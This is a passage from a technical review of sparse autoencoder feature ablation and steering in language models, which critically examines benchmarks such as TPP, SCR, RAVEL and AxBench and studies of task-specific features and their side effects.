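The most important addition to the P and Q table is a matched control, in which we ablate other features that fire about as often and as strongly as those in P. Suppose the control lowers the model's score by 3 points on arithmetic, 33 on code and 1 on translation. Then ablation easily damages performance on code, and most of the drop in code from ablating P would have nothing to do with which features we chose. After we subtract the control's effect, ablating P lowers the score by 37 points on arithmetic, 2 on code and 1 on translation,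 which makes P look highly selective for arithmetic.

One control set isn't enough, because results vary from set to set. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses 20 control sets, each with the same number of features as the task set and similar firing rates and average values. In the test where ablating nine task features lowered accuracy to 18%, ablating the control sets left it at 94% on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Comparing the task set with matched controls gives much better evidence than comparing it with random features.

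The other tasks should include some that resemble the target. If we had tested P only on translation, we would have missed the loss on code. Unrelated tasks are still useful for checking whether an edit has damaged the model in general.

We should also try several edit strengths. A weak edit has little effect on other tasks partly because it has little effect on any task. We can account for this by comparing edits that lower the target task's score by the same amount. If halving the strength of P's ablation also halved its effects, the weaker ablation would lower the arithmetic score by 20 points, as Q's does, but the code score by 17.5. Effects may not shrink in proportion to strength, so we have to measure them at each strength.

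Finally, features should be tested on different prompts from those used to find them. Li and Subramani used 1,000 prompts per task to choose features and 200 others to test them. But new prompts from the same template are only a partial safeguard. Munigety's ablation effects roughly halved when he changed the wording, so a fair test needs new phrasings as well as new names or numbers.

### Three benchmark measures

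SAEBench, a test suite by Karvonen and colleagues, includes three measures of whether we can change one concept without changing others. Two of them use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations.

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) starts with several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers in a collection of biographies. For each class, a probe learns to recognise its texts, and the method picks the features that contribute most to that probe. It then ablates one class's features and measures the accuracy of every probe:

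TPP = (average drop for the class whose features we ablate) − (average drop for the other classes)

If ablating the dentist features lowers the dentist probe's score by 12 points and the other probes' scores by 2 points on average, the result for dentists is the difference, 0.10. This measure has the same form as the summary that ranked P above Q, so it also gives higher scores to large drops.

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) tests whether ablation can remove a misleading cue. A probe learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender instead of profession. The method ablates the features most associated with gender and tests the probe on a balanced set of biographies:

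SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_unbiased − A_biased)

A_biased is the probe's accuracy before the ablation, A_ablated is its accuracy afterwards, and A_unbiased is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If these are 62%, 74% and 92%, the score is 12/30 = 0.4, so the ablation closed 40% of the gap between the two probes.

Both measures test whether the information a probe uses is in separate features. Neither requires the model to produce text, and the model may use different information when it answers a question.

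RAVEL does test the model's answers. It takes two entities, such as Paris and Tokyo, and copies the values of some features from the Tokyo token to the Paris token. The aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that people in Paris speak French. RAVEL has two scores:

- The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes to the new value.
- The isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same.

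The overall score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. Reporting them separately helps because an edit that changes nothing would have a perfect isolation score, and an edit that replaces everything about Paris could have a high cause score.

A learned mask selects which features to copy, and it is trained to increase both scores. RAVEL therefore shows how selective an edit can be when the features are chosen to make it selective, which is a more favourable test than choosing them by when they fire. A high cause score shows that copying the features is enough to change the answer, but not that the model depends on them.

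### Chanin's audit

In one test of whether these measures are reliable, Chanin ran each measure five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The last column of the table shows how much two SAEs' scores must differ, after a single run of each, to be reasonably confident that one SAE is better.

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
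|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, 50 features ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features ablated | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features ablated | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

TPP was noisiest for small sets of features. With 10 features, its average was only 0.025 and the standard deviation was 39% of that. The score also rose steeply with the number of features ablated, so scores for sets of different sizes are not comparable.

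RAVEL's overall score, the average of its cause and isolation scores, varied far less between runs than either of them. The isolation score had a standard deviation of 0.018, and the cause score had about the same, but the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.001. If the two scores had varied independently, it would have been about 0.013. Presumably the balance between cause and isolation differs with the mask learned in each run, and a gain in one nearly cancels a loss in the other.

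Chanin also trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and measured them throughout training. With 500 features ablated, TPP and SCR both fell as training went on, as if less training made a better SAE. SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even with 10 features. Karvonen and colleagues had already found that SAEs trained on a model with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model. They warned against comparing the two scores, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy.

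A score might fall with training because some real property of the SAE gets worse, so the fall doesn't prove that the measure is wrong. To check this, Chanin used artificial activations made from 16,384 known feature directions. The 35 SAEs had only 4,096 features each, so they were expected to learn mainly the most common quarter of the directions. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones.

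| Features ablated | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, on common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, on features too rare for the SAE to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP tracked SAE quality better on features that the SAEs were not expected to contain, which suggests that it measures something other than how well an SAE separates features. SCR looked reasonable with 10 features, but with 500 it tended to rank better SAEs below worse ones. Even with 10, an artificial SAE with perfect features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

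Chanin recommends avoiding both measures. They can still detect severe failures. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions, SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004. But most comparisons between SAEs concern much smaller differences.

RAVEL did best of the three in the audit. Its overall score is repeatable, but we don't know how well it tracks the quality of an SAE, because RAVEL needs a real model to answer questions and Chanin therefore couldn't run it on the artificial data. The SAE with shuffled directions still scored 0.29, so a useless SAE can score above zero.

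The audit also weakens part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, because Karvonen and colleagues' finding that these SAEs separate concepts better rests partly on SCR and TPP. Results on RAVEL supported the finding too, so it may well be right, but the size of the advantage is less certain.

### General, control and robust specificity

The three benchmark measures all test concepts that resemble the target, such as other professions or other facts about the same city. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, propose a framework that covers a wider range of side effects. It divides selective effect into three parts:

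- General specificity means that the edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it preserves behaviour closely related to the target.
- Robust specificity means that it still preserves this related behaviour on unusual or adversarial prompts.

Their main example is steering a model to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, while preserving a related behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. To measure general specificity, they test the model's fluency and its performance on MMLU and school mathematics problems. To measure control specificity, they use ordinary harmful requests. To measure robust specificity, they begin such requests with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Each result is the steered model's score minus the original model's score.

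In these experiments, steering mostly preserved unrelated abilities and the related behaviour on ordinary prompts, but it consistently failed to preserve that behaviour on the altered prompts. The experiments didn't test steering with SAE features, so it is unclear how far this result applies to feature edits.

Part of the contrast may arise because Goyal and Daumé used ordinary prompts to choose the steering strength that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones. The control test therefore measured something they had already tuned the edits to preserve, but the tuning had not included jailbreaks. The robustness test is more informative about how an edited model will behave after release, when users can write whatever they like.

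Few earlier studies made such checks. Goyal and Daumé list twelve steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included tests of fluency or general performance, two included tests of related behaviour, and none included tests of whether the results held when the prompts changed. Some, including Chalnev and colleagues' SAE-Targeted Steering, were checked only for whether the text was coherent.

For an arithmetic feature, we could use translation to test general specificity and code to test control specificity. To test robust specificity, we might give the model programs in a rare language or with misleading variable names. The framework doesn't determine which tasks count as related, so we have to choose them.

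### Whether "one task" is well defined

All these tests assume that we can tell where one task ends and another begins. But many programs require arithmetic, so a feature the model uses to add numbers should affect both arithmetic and code. Templeton and colleagues' feature for functions that add numbers involves both. If two tasks require the same skill, overlap between their features may reflect how the model works rather than a flaw in the features.

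Li and Subramani suggest that their results may reflect operations that the model developed in training and can reuse for many behaviours, such as finding information earlier in the prompt. Reusing these operations could even help the model generalise. On this view, it would be a mistake to look for a separate set of features for each task, with no overlap.

Overlap alone doesn't show that two tasks share a skill, because the shared parts can also be ones that the model needs for almost anything. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found 17 heads and MLPs that mattered for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLPs. One of the three attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which has nothing to do with any particular task.

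We can often distinguish these cases by dividing the tasks further. In the P and Q table, ablating P costs 35 points on code. Suppose half of the test programs need arithmetic and half don't. If the model loses 70 points on the programs with arithmetic and none on the others, P is probably specific to calculation, which both tasks require. If it loses 35 points on each half, P must do something else that code depends on. A loss on translation as well would suggest that the model needs P more generally.

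The choice of tasks can also make features look less specific than they are. Two of Li and Subramani's six tasks were the easy and the challenging questions from the same science benchmark, and their specificity gap counts these as separate tasks. Helping with both therefore lowers a feature's gap, although we could equally well describe the feature as specific to the single task of answering science questions.

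If we define a task too narrowly, we may find features for its format. The 256 shared features in the indirect object experiment are an example, if they do encode the sentence template. Such features could fire only on the test sentences and still have nothing to do with identifying a recipient. Rewording the prompts while keeping the problem the same would help to distinguish features for the format from features for the ability.

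How broadly to define the task depends on what the edit is for. A developer who wants a model to stop doing arithmetic cannot expect it to keep writing programs that require sums, so those programs are scored as part of the target task. If the model also gets worse at writing programs that need no sums, that counts as a collateral change.

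## Whether features found for one task belong to it alone

If every task had its own features, the feature sets for different tasks would not overlap, and ablating one set would not affect performance on the other tasks. Several teams have measured how much the sets overlap. Very few have ablated one task's features and then tested the model on another task, although that is closer to what someone editing a model needs to know.

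### Five tasks and three SAEs

The most detailed comparison of task sets is *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, which Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues published in July 2026. They studied Gemma 2 2B with three SAEs for the residual stream after layer 12: a ReLU, a TopK and a Matryoshka SAE, each with about 65,000 features. Four of their tasks are in-context tasks, where the model has to work out what to do from the prompt:

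- Copying: a string of random words appears twice, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- Labelling: the prompt assigns a label to each of several word pairs, such as "find" for "produce" and "smell". The model has to spot one of the pairs among unrelated words and give its label.
- Invented rules: the prompt contains rules about made-up categories, and the model has to apply one to a new name.
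- Translation: the prompt lists some words with their translations, and the model has to translate another word.

The words in the first three tasks are random or made up, so the model can't answer from memory. Translation also requires vocabulary the model learned in training. A fifth task, from the RAVEL benchmark, is to name a city's country, which depends on a memorised fact.

For each in-context task, the team collected 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, in 1,000 families of 50. Prompts in the same family share their examples, labels or rules and differ in the final query. The team added a feature to the task set if it was active at the last token before the answer on at least 90% of all prompts, and also on at least 90% of the prompts in at least 90% of the families. The family condition removes features that depend on particular wording. For example, a feature that fired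 on every prompt in 850 families but on only 80% of the prompts in the other 150 would be active on 97% of all prompts, but it would be excluded because only 85% of the families reach the 90% threshold.

The sharp cutoff can hide the fact that tasks share a feature. A feature active on 95% of copying prompts and 85% of labelling prompts would count only as a copying feature.

### How much the task sets overlap

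The table shows how many features the team selected for each task. The city features come from a different method, the learned mask used in RAVEL.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Labelling | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| Invented rules | 78 | 22 | 20 |
| Translation | 27 | 14 | 16 |
| A city's country | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |

Hoang and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks' sets of features by Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. The highest value was 0.40, for copying and labelling in the TopK SAE. In the Matryoshka SAE, labelling had an overlap of 0.36 with translation and 0.31 with invented rules. The highest value in the ReLU SAE was only 0.13, for labelling and invented rules.

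The sets are small enough to work out the counts behind these figures. An overlap of 0.40 between sets of 5 and 9 features means they share 4 of their 10 distinct features, so four of the five copying features are also labelling features. In the Matryoshka SAE, 8 of the 14 labelling features are also in the translation set, and 8 are in the set for invented rules. In the ReLU SAE, 12 of the 25 labelling features are among the 78 for invented rules.

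Sharing looks more common in the counts than in the Jaccard figures. Sets of 25 and 78 features could not have an overlap above 0.32, even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. About half of the smaller set is shared in one SAE and four fifths in the other, so the gap between 0.13 and 0.40 exaggerates the difference between them. Hoang's team describe most of the selected features as task-specific, but this isn't true of every task in the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

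The team suggests that the common features support something all in-context tasks need, such as finding an earlier part of the prompt and using what came after it. That is plausible, but the features might instead respond to any list of examples that ends where an answer should go. Checking whether they fire on lists that don't require an answer would help distinguish these explanations.

No in-context feature was in the set for a city's country in any of the SAEs. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the ReLU set for countries contains about 20% of the dictionary, and a random selection of 78 features would share about 15 with it.

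However, the two selection methods alone may explain the result. RAVEL's mask tends to drop a feature that has the same value for every city, because copying it from one city to another changes nothing. The 90% rule instead favours features that are active on nearly every prompt. RAVEL also edits features at the city's name, while the 90% rule uses those at the last token of the prompt. We therefore don't know how many of the in-context features are also active when the model recalls a country. Hoang and colleagues likewise limit their claim to the selected sets rather than the whole dictionary.

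### Ablating each set on its own task

The team then ablated each in-context set at the last token of the prompt, keeping the reconstruction error, and measured accuracy on the task the features came from. Accuracy without ablation is 100% because they used only prompts the model had answered correctly. Each table cell gives the percent accuracy after ablating the task set, followed by the average for its 20 matched control sets.

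| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 / 98.3 | 65.1 / 95.7 | 64.3 / 95.8 |
| Labelling | 76.5 / 93.4 | 18.4 / 93.6 | 19.9 / 94.7 |
| Invented rules | 71.3 / 94.4 | 47.1 / 95.7 | 17.9 / 92.1 |
| Translation | 89.9 / 98.7 | 72.9 / 98.2 | 66.0 / 97.5 |

In all 12 cases, ablating the task set did more damage than ablating the controls on average. The gap was widest for the nine labelling features in the TopK SAE, the example from the previous section. The model relies on these features for the task. The effects were much weaker in the ReLU SAE. Ablating 78 features for invented rules there did less damage than ablating 20 in the Matryoshka SAE, so the result depends partly on which SAE is used.

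These ablations tested the model only on the task the features came from. The results show that the model needs the features for that task, but it may need them just as much for the other three. Matched controls don't help with this question, because they compare different features on the same task.

The overlaps suggest that ablating one task's features would also do some harm to other tasks. In the TopK SAE, the nine labelling features include four of the five copying features. Ablating all five copying features lowered copying accuracy to 65.1%, so ablating the labelling features should also make copying worse, unless the fifth copying feature caused most of that drop.

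### Scoring the other tasks

For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani divided the important model components into those that both tasks share and those that only one has, to find out where any task-specific effect comes from. The same design would settle whether the TopK features are task-specific if we separately ablated the four shared features and the five found only for labelling, scoring both tasks each time. If ablating the five lowered accuracy on labelling but did not change it on copying, we could call them specific to labelling, at least compared with copying.

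*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) groups SAE features that are active together into components, then ablates the components found for one task while testing the model on others. The tasks include recalling facts about countries, translating words and changing the form of verbs.

Ablating the components for country facts mostly left accuracy at or near 100%. Translation got slightly worse, possibly because some information about countries and languages overlaps. Ablating the translation components had little effect on the other tasks. But ablating the components for verbs lowered accuracy on every task, with the lowest scores between 62% and 73%.

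The country components were also more specific than the task they came from. Removing the components for some country facts left the model able to recall others. Each component seems to concern a particular fact or a small group of facts, and there may be no set of features for recalling country facts in general. At least some of the verb components, found with the same method, are broader than their task, because the model also needs them for unrelated tasks.

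### How a feature's effect changes between prompts

Even within one task, a feature may not do the same thing each time. Hoang's team ablated their in-context features one at a time and found that only 3 of 239 consistently pushed the logits in one direction. To classify the effects, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation with and without the feature, so the SAE's errors couldn't cause the difference between the two runs.

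The average similarity of these effects does not fully describe them. Suppose a feature pushes the logits in one direction on 32 prompts and in the opposite direction on the other 32. The average cosine similarity over all pairs is −1/63, or about −0.02, as if the effects had no pattern, even though they all lie along a single line. If the two groups of effects are instead at right angles, the average is 0.49.

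The team therefore tested for several patterns, starting with the most specific:

- One direction: the average similarity is at least 0.8.
- One line: the effects lie along the same line but point both ways, with at least 15% of the prompts on each side.
- Clusters: the effects fall into two to four groups, each with its own direction.
- A few dimensions: a small number of directions accounts for nearly all the variation, either in the effects themselves or around their average.

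If a feature fitted none of these categories, the researchers looked for weaker signs of a pattern and called its effects diffuse if they were spread over many dimensions. Nearly all the in-context features either had diffuse effects or fitted no category. The 14 features selected for copying, the task that depends least on anything learned in training, showed no clear pattern.

Hoang and colleagues attribute this to the content the model copies or looks up, which changes from prompt to prompt. The same applies to translation, since a feature active on nearly every translation prompt contributes to many different words.

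If this explanation is right, the features for a city's country should have more consistent effects, because each one can stand for the same fact whenever it is active. The table shows results for the features that were active on enough prompts to test.

| Result | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features tested | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| No category fitted | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
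| A few dimensions | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| One direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| One line or clusters | 12 | 11 | 3 |

About 19% of the country features had effects in a few dimensions, compared with 1.3% of the in-context features. But the country features were no more likely to push in one steady direction. The team suggest that the effect of removing a feature for France depends on the prompt's wording. Removing it might make other countries' names more likely in one sentence and change the grammar in another.

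The difference between the two groups may also come from how their features were selected. The 90% rule picks features that are active whatever the answer is, so we expect few of them to favour a particular answer. The mask picks features because they carry the answer. Selecting both groups with the same method would show how much of the difference comes from the tasks themselves.

These effects varied between prompts of a single task, so the variation doesn't show that a feature serves several tasks. It mainly shows that an edit's effect on a few prompts is a poor guide to its effect on others. All of these results come from one layer of one small model.

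### Predicting side effects before an edit

Cross-task tests require many edits and many prompts. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) therefore tried to use a feature's basic properties to predict how widely the effects of editing it would spread. He studied 300 features in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The idea is that a small edit has roughly linear effects. Let φ_j(h) be the value of feature j in a later layer when the activation at the edited layer is h. Adding α times the direction d_f changes this value by about

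Δu_j ≈ α ∇φ_j(h) · d_f

The gradient ∇φ_j(h) shows how sensitive the later feature is to changes in each direction. With d3 = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example and α = 1, three later features with gradients of (0.1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, −0.6) change by 0.06, 0.7 and 0. An edit therefore affects many later features if its direction overlaps with their gradients. The gradients also depend on h, so the same edit can affect different features in different texts.

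Duan added each feature's direction, at a strength of 1, to the last token of short passages from Wikipedia and measured two things:

- Stability is the average cosine similarity between the change in the logits on each passage and the average change over all passages. One version ignores the sign, so that opposite effects count as consistent.
- Collateral spread is the number of later features, from a fixed list, whose values change by more than 0.05. For the practical test below, he divided this number by the size of the change in the logits, because larger edits naturally affect more features.

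With a threshold of 0.05, the example edit has a spread of 2, although one of the two features hardly changes. The measure also counts later features that must change for the edit to work. If raising a feature for London makes the model write about London, some later features for London should respond, and we wouldn't call that a side effect. A change in a later feature also doesn't necessarily alter the answer to any question, so collateral spread is only a rough substitute for scoring other tasks.

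Duan predicted both measures with a linear model that used four kinds of information: the geometry of the feature's weights, such as how close its direction is to others; how often it fires; which features fire with it; and how its direction directly affects the logits. He left out how strongly the feature fires. The table shows the rank correlations between predicted and measured values for features he had not used to fit the model. The last column shows the improvement over predicting from firing frequency alone, averaged across eight measures.

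| Model | Stability (signed) | Later features changed | Improvement over frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

These predictions are moderately good, but the Llama figure of 0.63 may overstate how well stability can be predicted. The directions in that SAE differ in length, so adding each one at a strength of 1 makes some edits larger than others, and part of the prediction probably reflects the size of the edit. In Gemma, the version of stability that ignores the sign was not predictable, with a correlation of 0.03.

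Duan also tested whether the predictions help choose features. He ranked features that the model had not seen, took the 25 to 32 with the best predictions and the same number with the worst, and steered with both groups on new passages. He chose the groups to have similar predicted effect sizes. In the table, the first number is for the group with the best predictions, and an asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

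| Model | Stability (unsigned, higher is better) | Spread per unit of effect (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214* | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212* | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Choosing features this way improved both measures only in GPT-2. In Llama it reduced the spread by about a quarter without making the effects more stable. The improvement in Gemma was 4%, and the two groups differed slightly in effect size, which might account for some of the improvement.

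The best single predictor of spread differed between models. In GPT-2, it was how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours. Given Khan and colleagues' results on refusal features, this suggests that the easiest features to steer may also have the widest side effects. In Pythia and Llama, however, the best predictor was the size of the direction's immediate effect on the logits. Someone working with a new model would therefore have to steer a few hundred features to fit the predictor, and would save effort only on the features after that.

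The stability scores may matter more than the predictions. In Gemma and Llama, even the features chosen for good behaviour scored only about 0.2, so adding the same feature changed the logits in largely unrelated ways from one passage to the next. Hoang's team found something similar when removing features in Gemma, and Duan's result extends the finding to adding them, in a larger model and on ordinary text.

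These results may not hold for stronger edits. A strength of 1 is far below the 200 that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used to change the style of Gemma 2 2B, and the linear approximation becomes less accurate as edits grow. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral spread was no longer significant at a strength of 2, though the advantage in stability remained.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

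Three other studies report a single figure for the overlap between tasks, ranging from about 5% to 91%. To interpret such a figure, we need to know how much two unrelated sets would overlap. If each set contains a share p of all the features, chosen at random, they have about p² of the features in common, and the expected Jaccard similarity is about

J = p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

If two sets of features are chosen at random, their expected overlap (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either) is about 0.03 when each set contains 5% of the features, 0.33 when each contains half, and 0.90 when each contains 95%. An overlap of 0.3 would therefore be strong evidence of sharing between small sets, but no evidence of it if each set contained half the dictionary.

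#### Spatial reasoning

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of spatial task in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B: inferring where one object is relative to another, tracking which way someone is facing after several turns, and calculating a position after a series of moves and rotations. The features for different kinds of task overlapped by 12% to 18%, so the team concluded that the models use largely distinct features for each.

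This conclusion doesn't follow from the figure. The team say that spatial features made up 3% to 5% of all the features they found. If the overlap of 12% to 18% is a Jaccard similarity and the features came from one dictionary, unrelated sets of that size would overlap by less than 3%. The overlap would then be at least four times the chance level, which would be evidence that the tasks share features.

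But An and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each kind of task, at whichever layer had the most readable spatial information. Features in different SAEs have no natural correspondence, so the overlap depends on how the team matched them, which they do not describe. The SAEs for Qwen also had 114,688 features but at most 420,000 tokens of training text, fewer than four per feature. Even two SAEs trained on the same task might not have much in common, and without comparing such a pair we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the tasks.

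The task about positions also requires arithmetic, which the other two tasks don't, and many of its wrong answers were arithmetic errors. Some of the features that only this task uses may therefore concern numbers rather than space.

The team's ablations don't show whether the features belong to one task alone, because the team reported only the effect on the task that the features came from. Ablating the top features lowered accuracy by 14.5% for calculating positions and by 29% for facing directions, while ablating non-spatial features had a negligible effect. But no model scored above 28% on facing directions, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, so a drop of 29 percentage points is impossible. If the figure is a relative drop, accuracy fell from 28% to about 20%, which is worse than guessing. The ablation may have changed which option the model picks most often, but it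 could not have removed much ability, because the model was barely better than guessing to begin with.

#### Weight changes in model merging

Model merging combines several fine-tuned copies of a model into one, usually by adding up the changes that fine-tuning made to their weights. The changes for different tasks can interfere. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap*, tried to reduce this interference by training SAEs on the weight changes, merging the sparse codes and decoding the result back into weights. The Jaccard similarity between tasks was 0.203 for the raw weight changes and 0.052 for the SAE codes. They take this difference as evidence that the SAE separates the tasks.

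Most of this reduction probably comes from sparsity alone. Only 8.33% of the entries in each code are active, so the formula gives an expected overlap of 0.043 for unrelated codes, nearly as high as the 0.052 the team measured. The raw weight changes have a different chance level, which depends on how large a change must be to count as active. The fall from 0.203 to 0.052 therefore doesn't show that the SAE found separate units for separate tasks.

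The merged models support this reading. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the SAE with a random projection, the average score on three tasks fell only from 31.6 to 31.0, which is less than the variation of about a point between runs of the SAE version. The codes also describe changes to weights rather than activations, so even a convincingly low overlap would not show that mathematics and programming activate different features while the model runs.

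#### Messages between agents

At the other extreme, Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, found that tasks shared almost all their active features. They studied two models that exchange vectors instead of text, and trained an SAE with 4,096 features on these messages. For each of nine benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, medicine and programming, they listed every feature that was active in at least one message. The Jaccard similarity between these lists averaged 0.906 over the 36 pairs of benchmarks.

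However, only 50 of the 4,096 features were ever active. If each benchmark activated a random 47 or 48 of those 50, the expected overlap would be about 0.90, so we would see this result even if the tasks had no special connection. Wu and Zhu warn about this and recommend comparing the overlap with that of random sets of the same size, taking into account how often each feature fires.

Frequency matters because a feature is included in a benchmark's set if it fires even once. The benchmarks had between 90 and 1,800 messages. A feature active in 1% of messages has about a 60% chance of appearing at least once in 90 messages and is almost certain to appear in 1,800. With enough messages, nearly every live feature ends up in every set, even if it fires constantly on one task and hardly at all on another.

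The small number of live features may reflect the messages rather than the tasks. Wu and Zhu trained SAEs with between 128 and 4,096 features, and about 50 were live at each size. The information in each message is concentrated in 18 of its 1,026 positions, so the SAE may have little variety to represent. The small differences in overlap between pairs of benchmarks also do not match how similar their subjects are. The lowest overlap, 0.878, was between two sets of mathematics problems, and the highest, 0.922, was between mathematics and programming.

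## How much control features give, and what else changes

Prompting and fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour, so training an SAE and editing its features is worthwhile only if it gives more control than these methods or does less damage to the model's other abilities. Several teams have tested for both advantages since 2024, mostly on small open models.

### How AxBench scores steering

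*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE features with prompting, fine-tuning and other steering methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The model has to carry out an instruction and work a given concept into its answer. The benchmark takes 500 concepts per layer from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope features and tests each on ten instructions.

GPT-4o mini rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how closely it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

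S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer on AxBench scores 0 overall if any of its three ratings is 0. In one test, Jørgensen and Hansen raised a feature for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly, which earned 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. When they raised a feature for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing, which scored 0 because it did not follow the instruction.

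Every steering method also needs a strength setting. Wu's team tried 14 strengths for each concept, kept the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

### The 2025 results

The table shows average scores for Gemma 2 9B, out of 2.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
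| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, adding | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, clamping | 0.126 | 0.120 |

LoReFT is a fine-tuning method that trains a small change to a model's activations instead of its weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu's team introduced, learns one direction per concept from 144 example answers, half of which contain the concept. The difference-in-means method uses the same examples but only subtracts the average activation for answers without the concept from the average for answers with it.

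An answer with no zero rating scores at least 1, so an average of 0.191 means that at least 81% of the answers steered with SAE features got a zero on at least one of concept, instruction and fluency. With prompting, at most 46% did.

Prompting also improved more with model size. It scored about 0.7 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.07 on the 9B model, while SAE features' scores hardly changed. A good prompt helps more when a model is better at following instructions, so the gap between prompting and SAE features may well be wider in today's models.

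Wu and colleagues blame part of the poor SAE result on the labels, which language models wrote and which tend to describe individual words instead of broader ideas. Steering with a mislabeled feature cannot produce the labeled concept, so they used the labeled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes detected concepts even better, at 0.940, but steered worse than SAE features, at 0.098.

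### Keeping only features that change the output

Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark included many features that could never have steered the model. They repeated the SAE test on both layers of Gemma 2 9B and dropped features with a low output score, which measures how much more likely raising a feature makes the words associated with it.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
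|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They report that the filtered features reach 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20. This is the features' score of 0.546 divided by LoRA's 0.602. ReFT-r1, which is also a steering method, scored higher than LoRA at that layer, and the features reach 87% of its score. They reach 51% of the score for prompting.

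Filtering also accounts for only part of the improvement over AxBench. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 before Arad's team removed any features, three quarters of the total gain. At layer 20, less than a third of the gain came before filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores differ from AxBench's because they sampled different instructions or because language model ratings are unstable. They also used a different rating model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

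Arad's team also averaged the ratings differently from AxBench, which probably affects the scores. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages the results. Arad's team first averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept, with 0, 2 and 2. Both answers score 0, so the AxBench average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which has a harmonic mean of 1.2, even though neither answer did both things. Averaging first can never give a lower score, so we shouldn't compare the new SAE scores directly with AxBench's figures for LoRA or ReFT-r1.

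The filter also removes a concept from the SAE average if the concept's feature fails, but the concept stays in the averages for prompting and fine-tuning. The filter is still useful to someone who can choose among many features, but not to someone who needs a particular concept whose only known feature fails.

### Matching features to labeled posts

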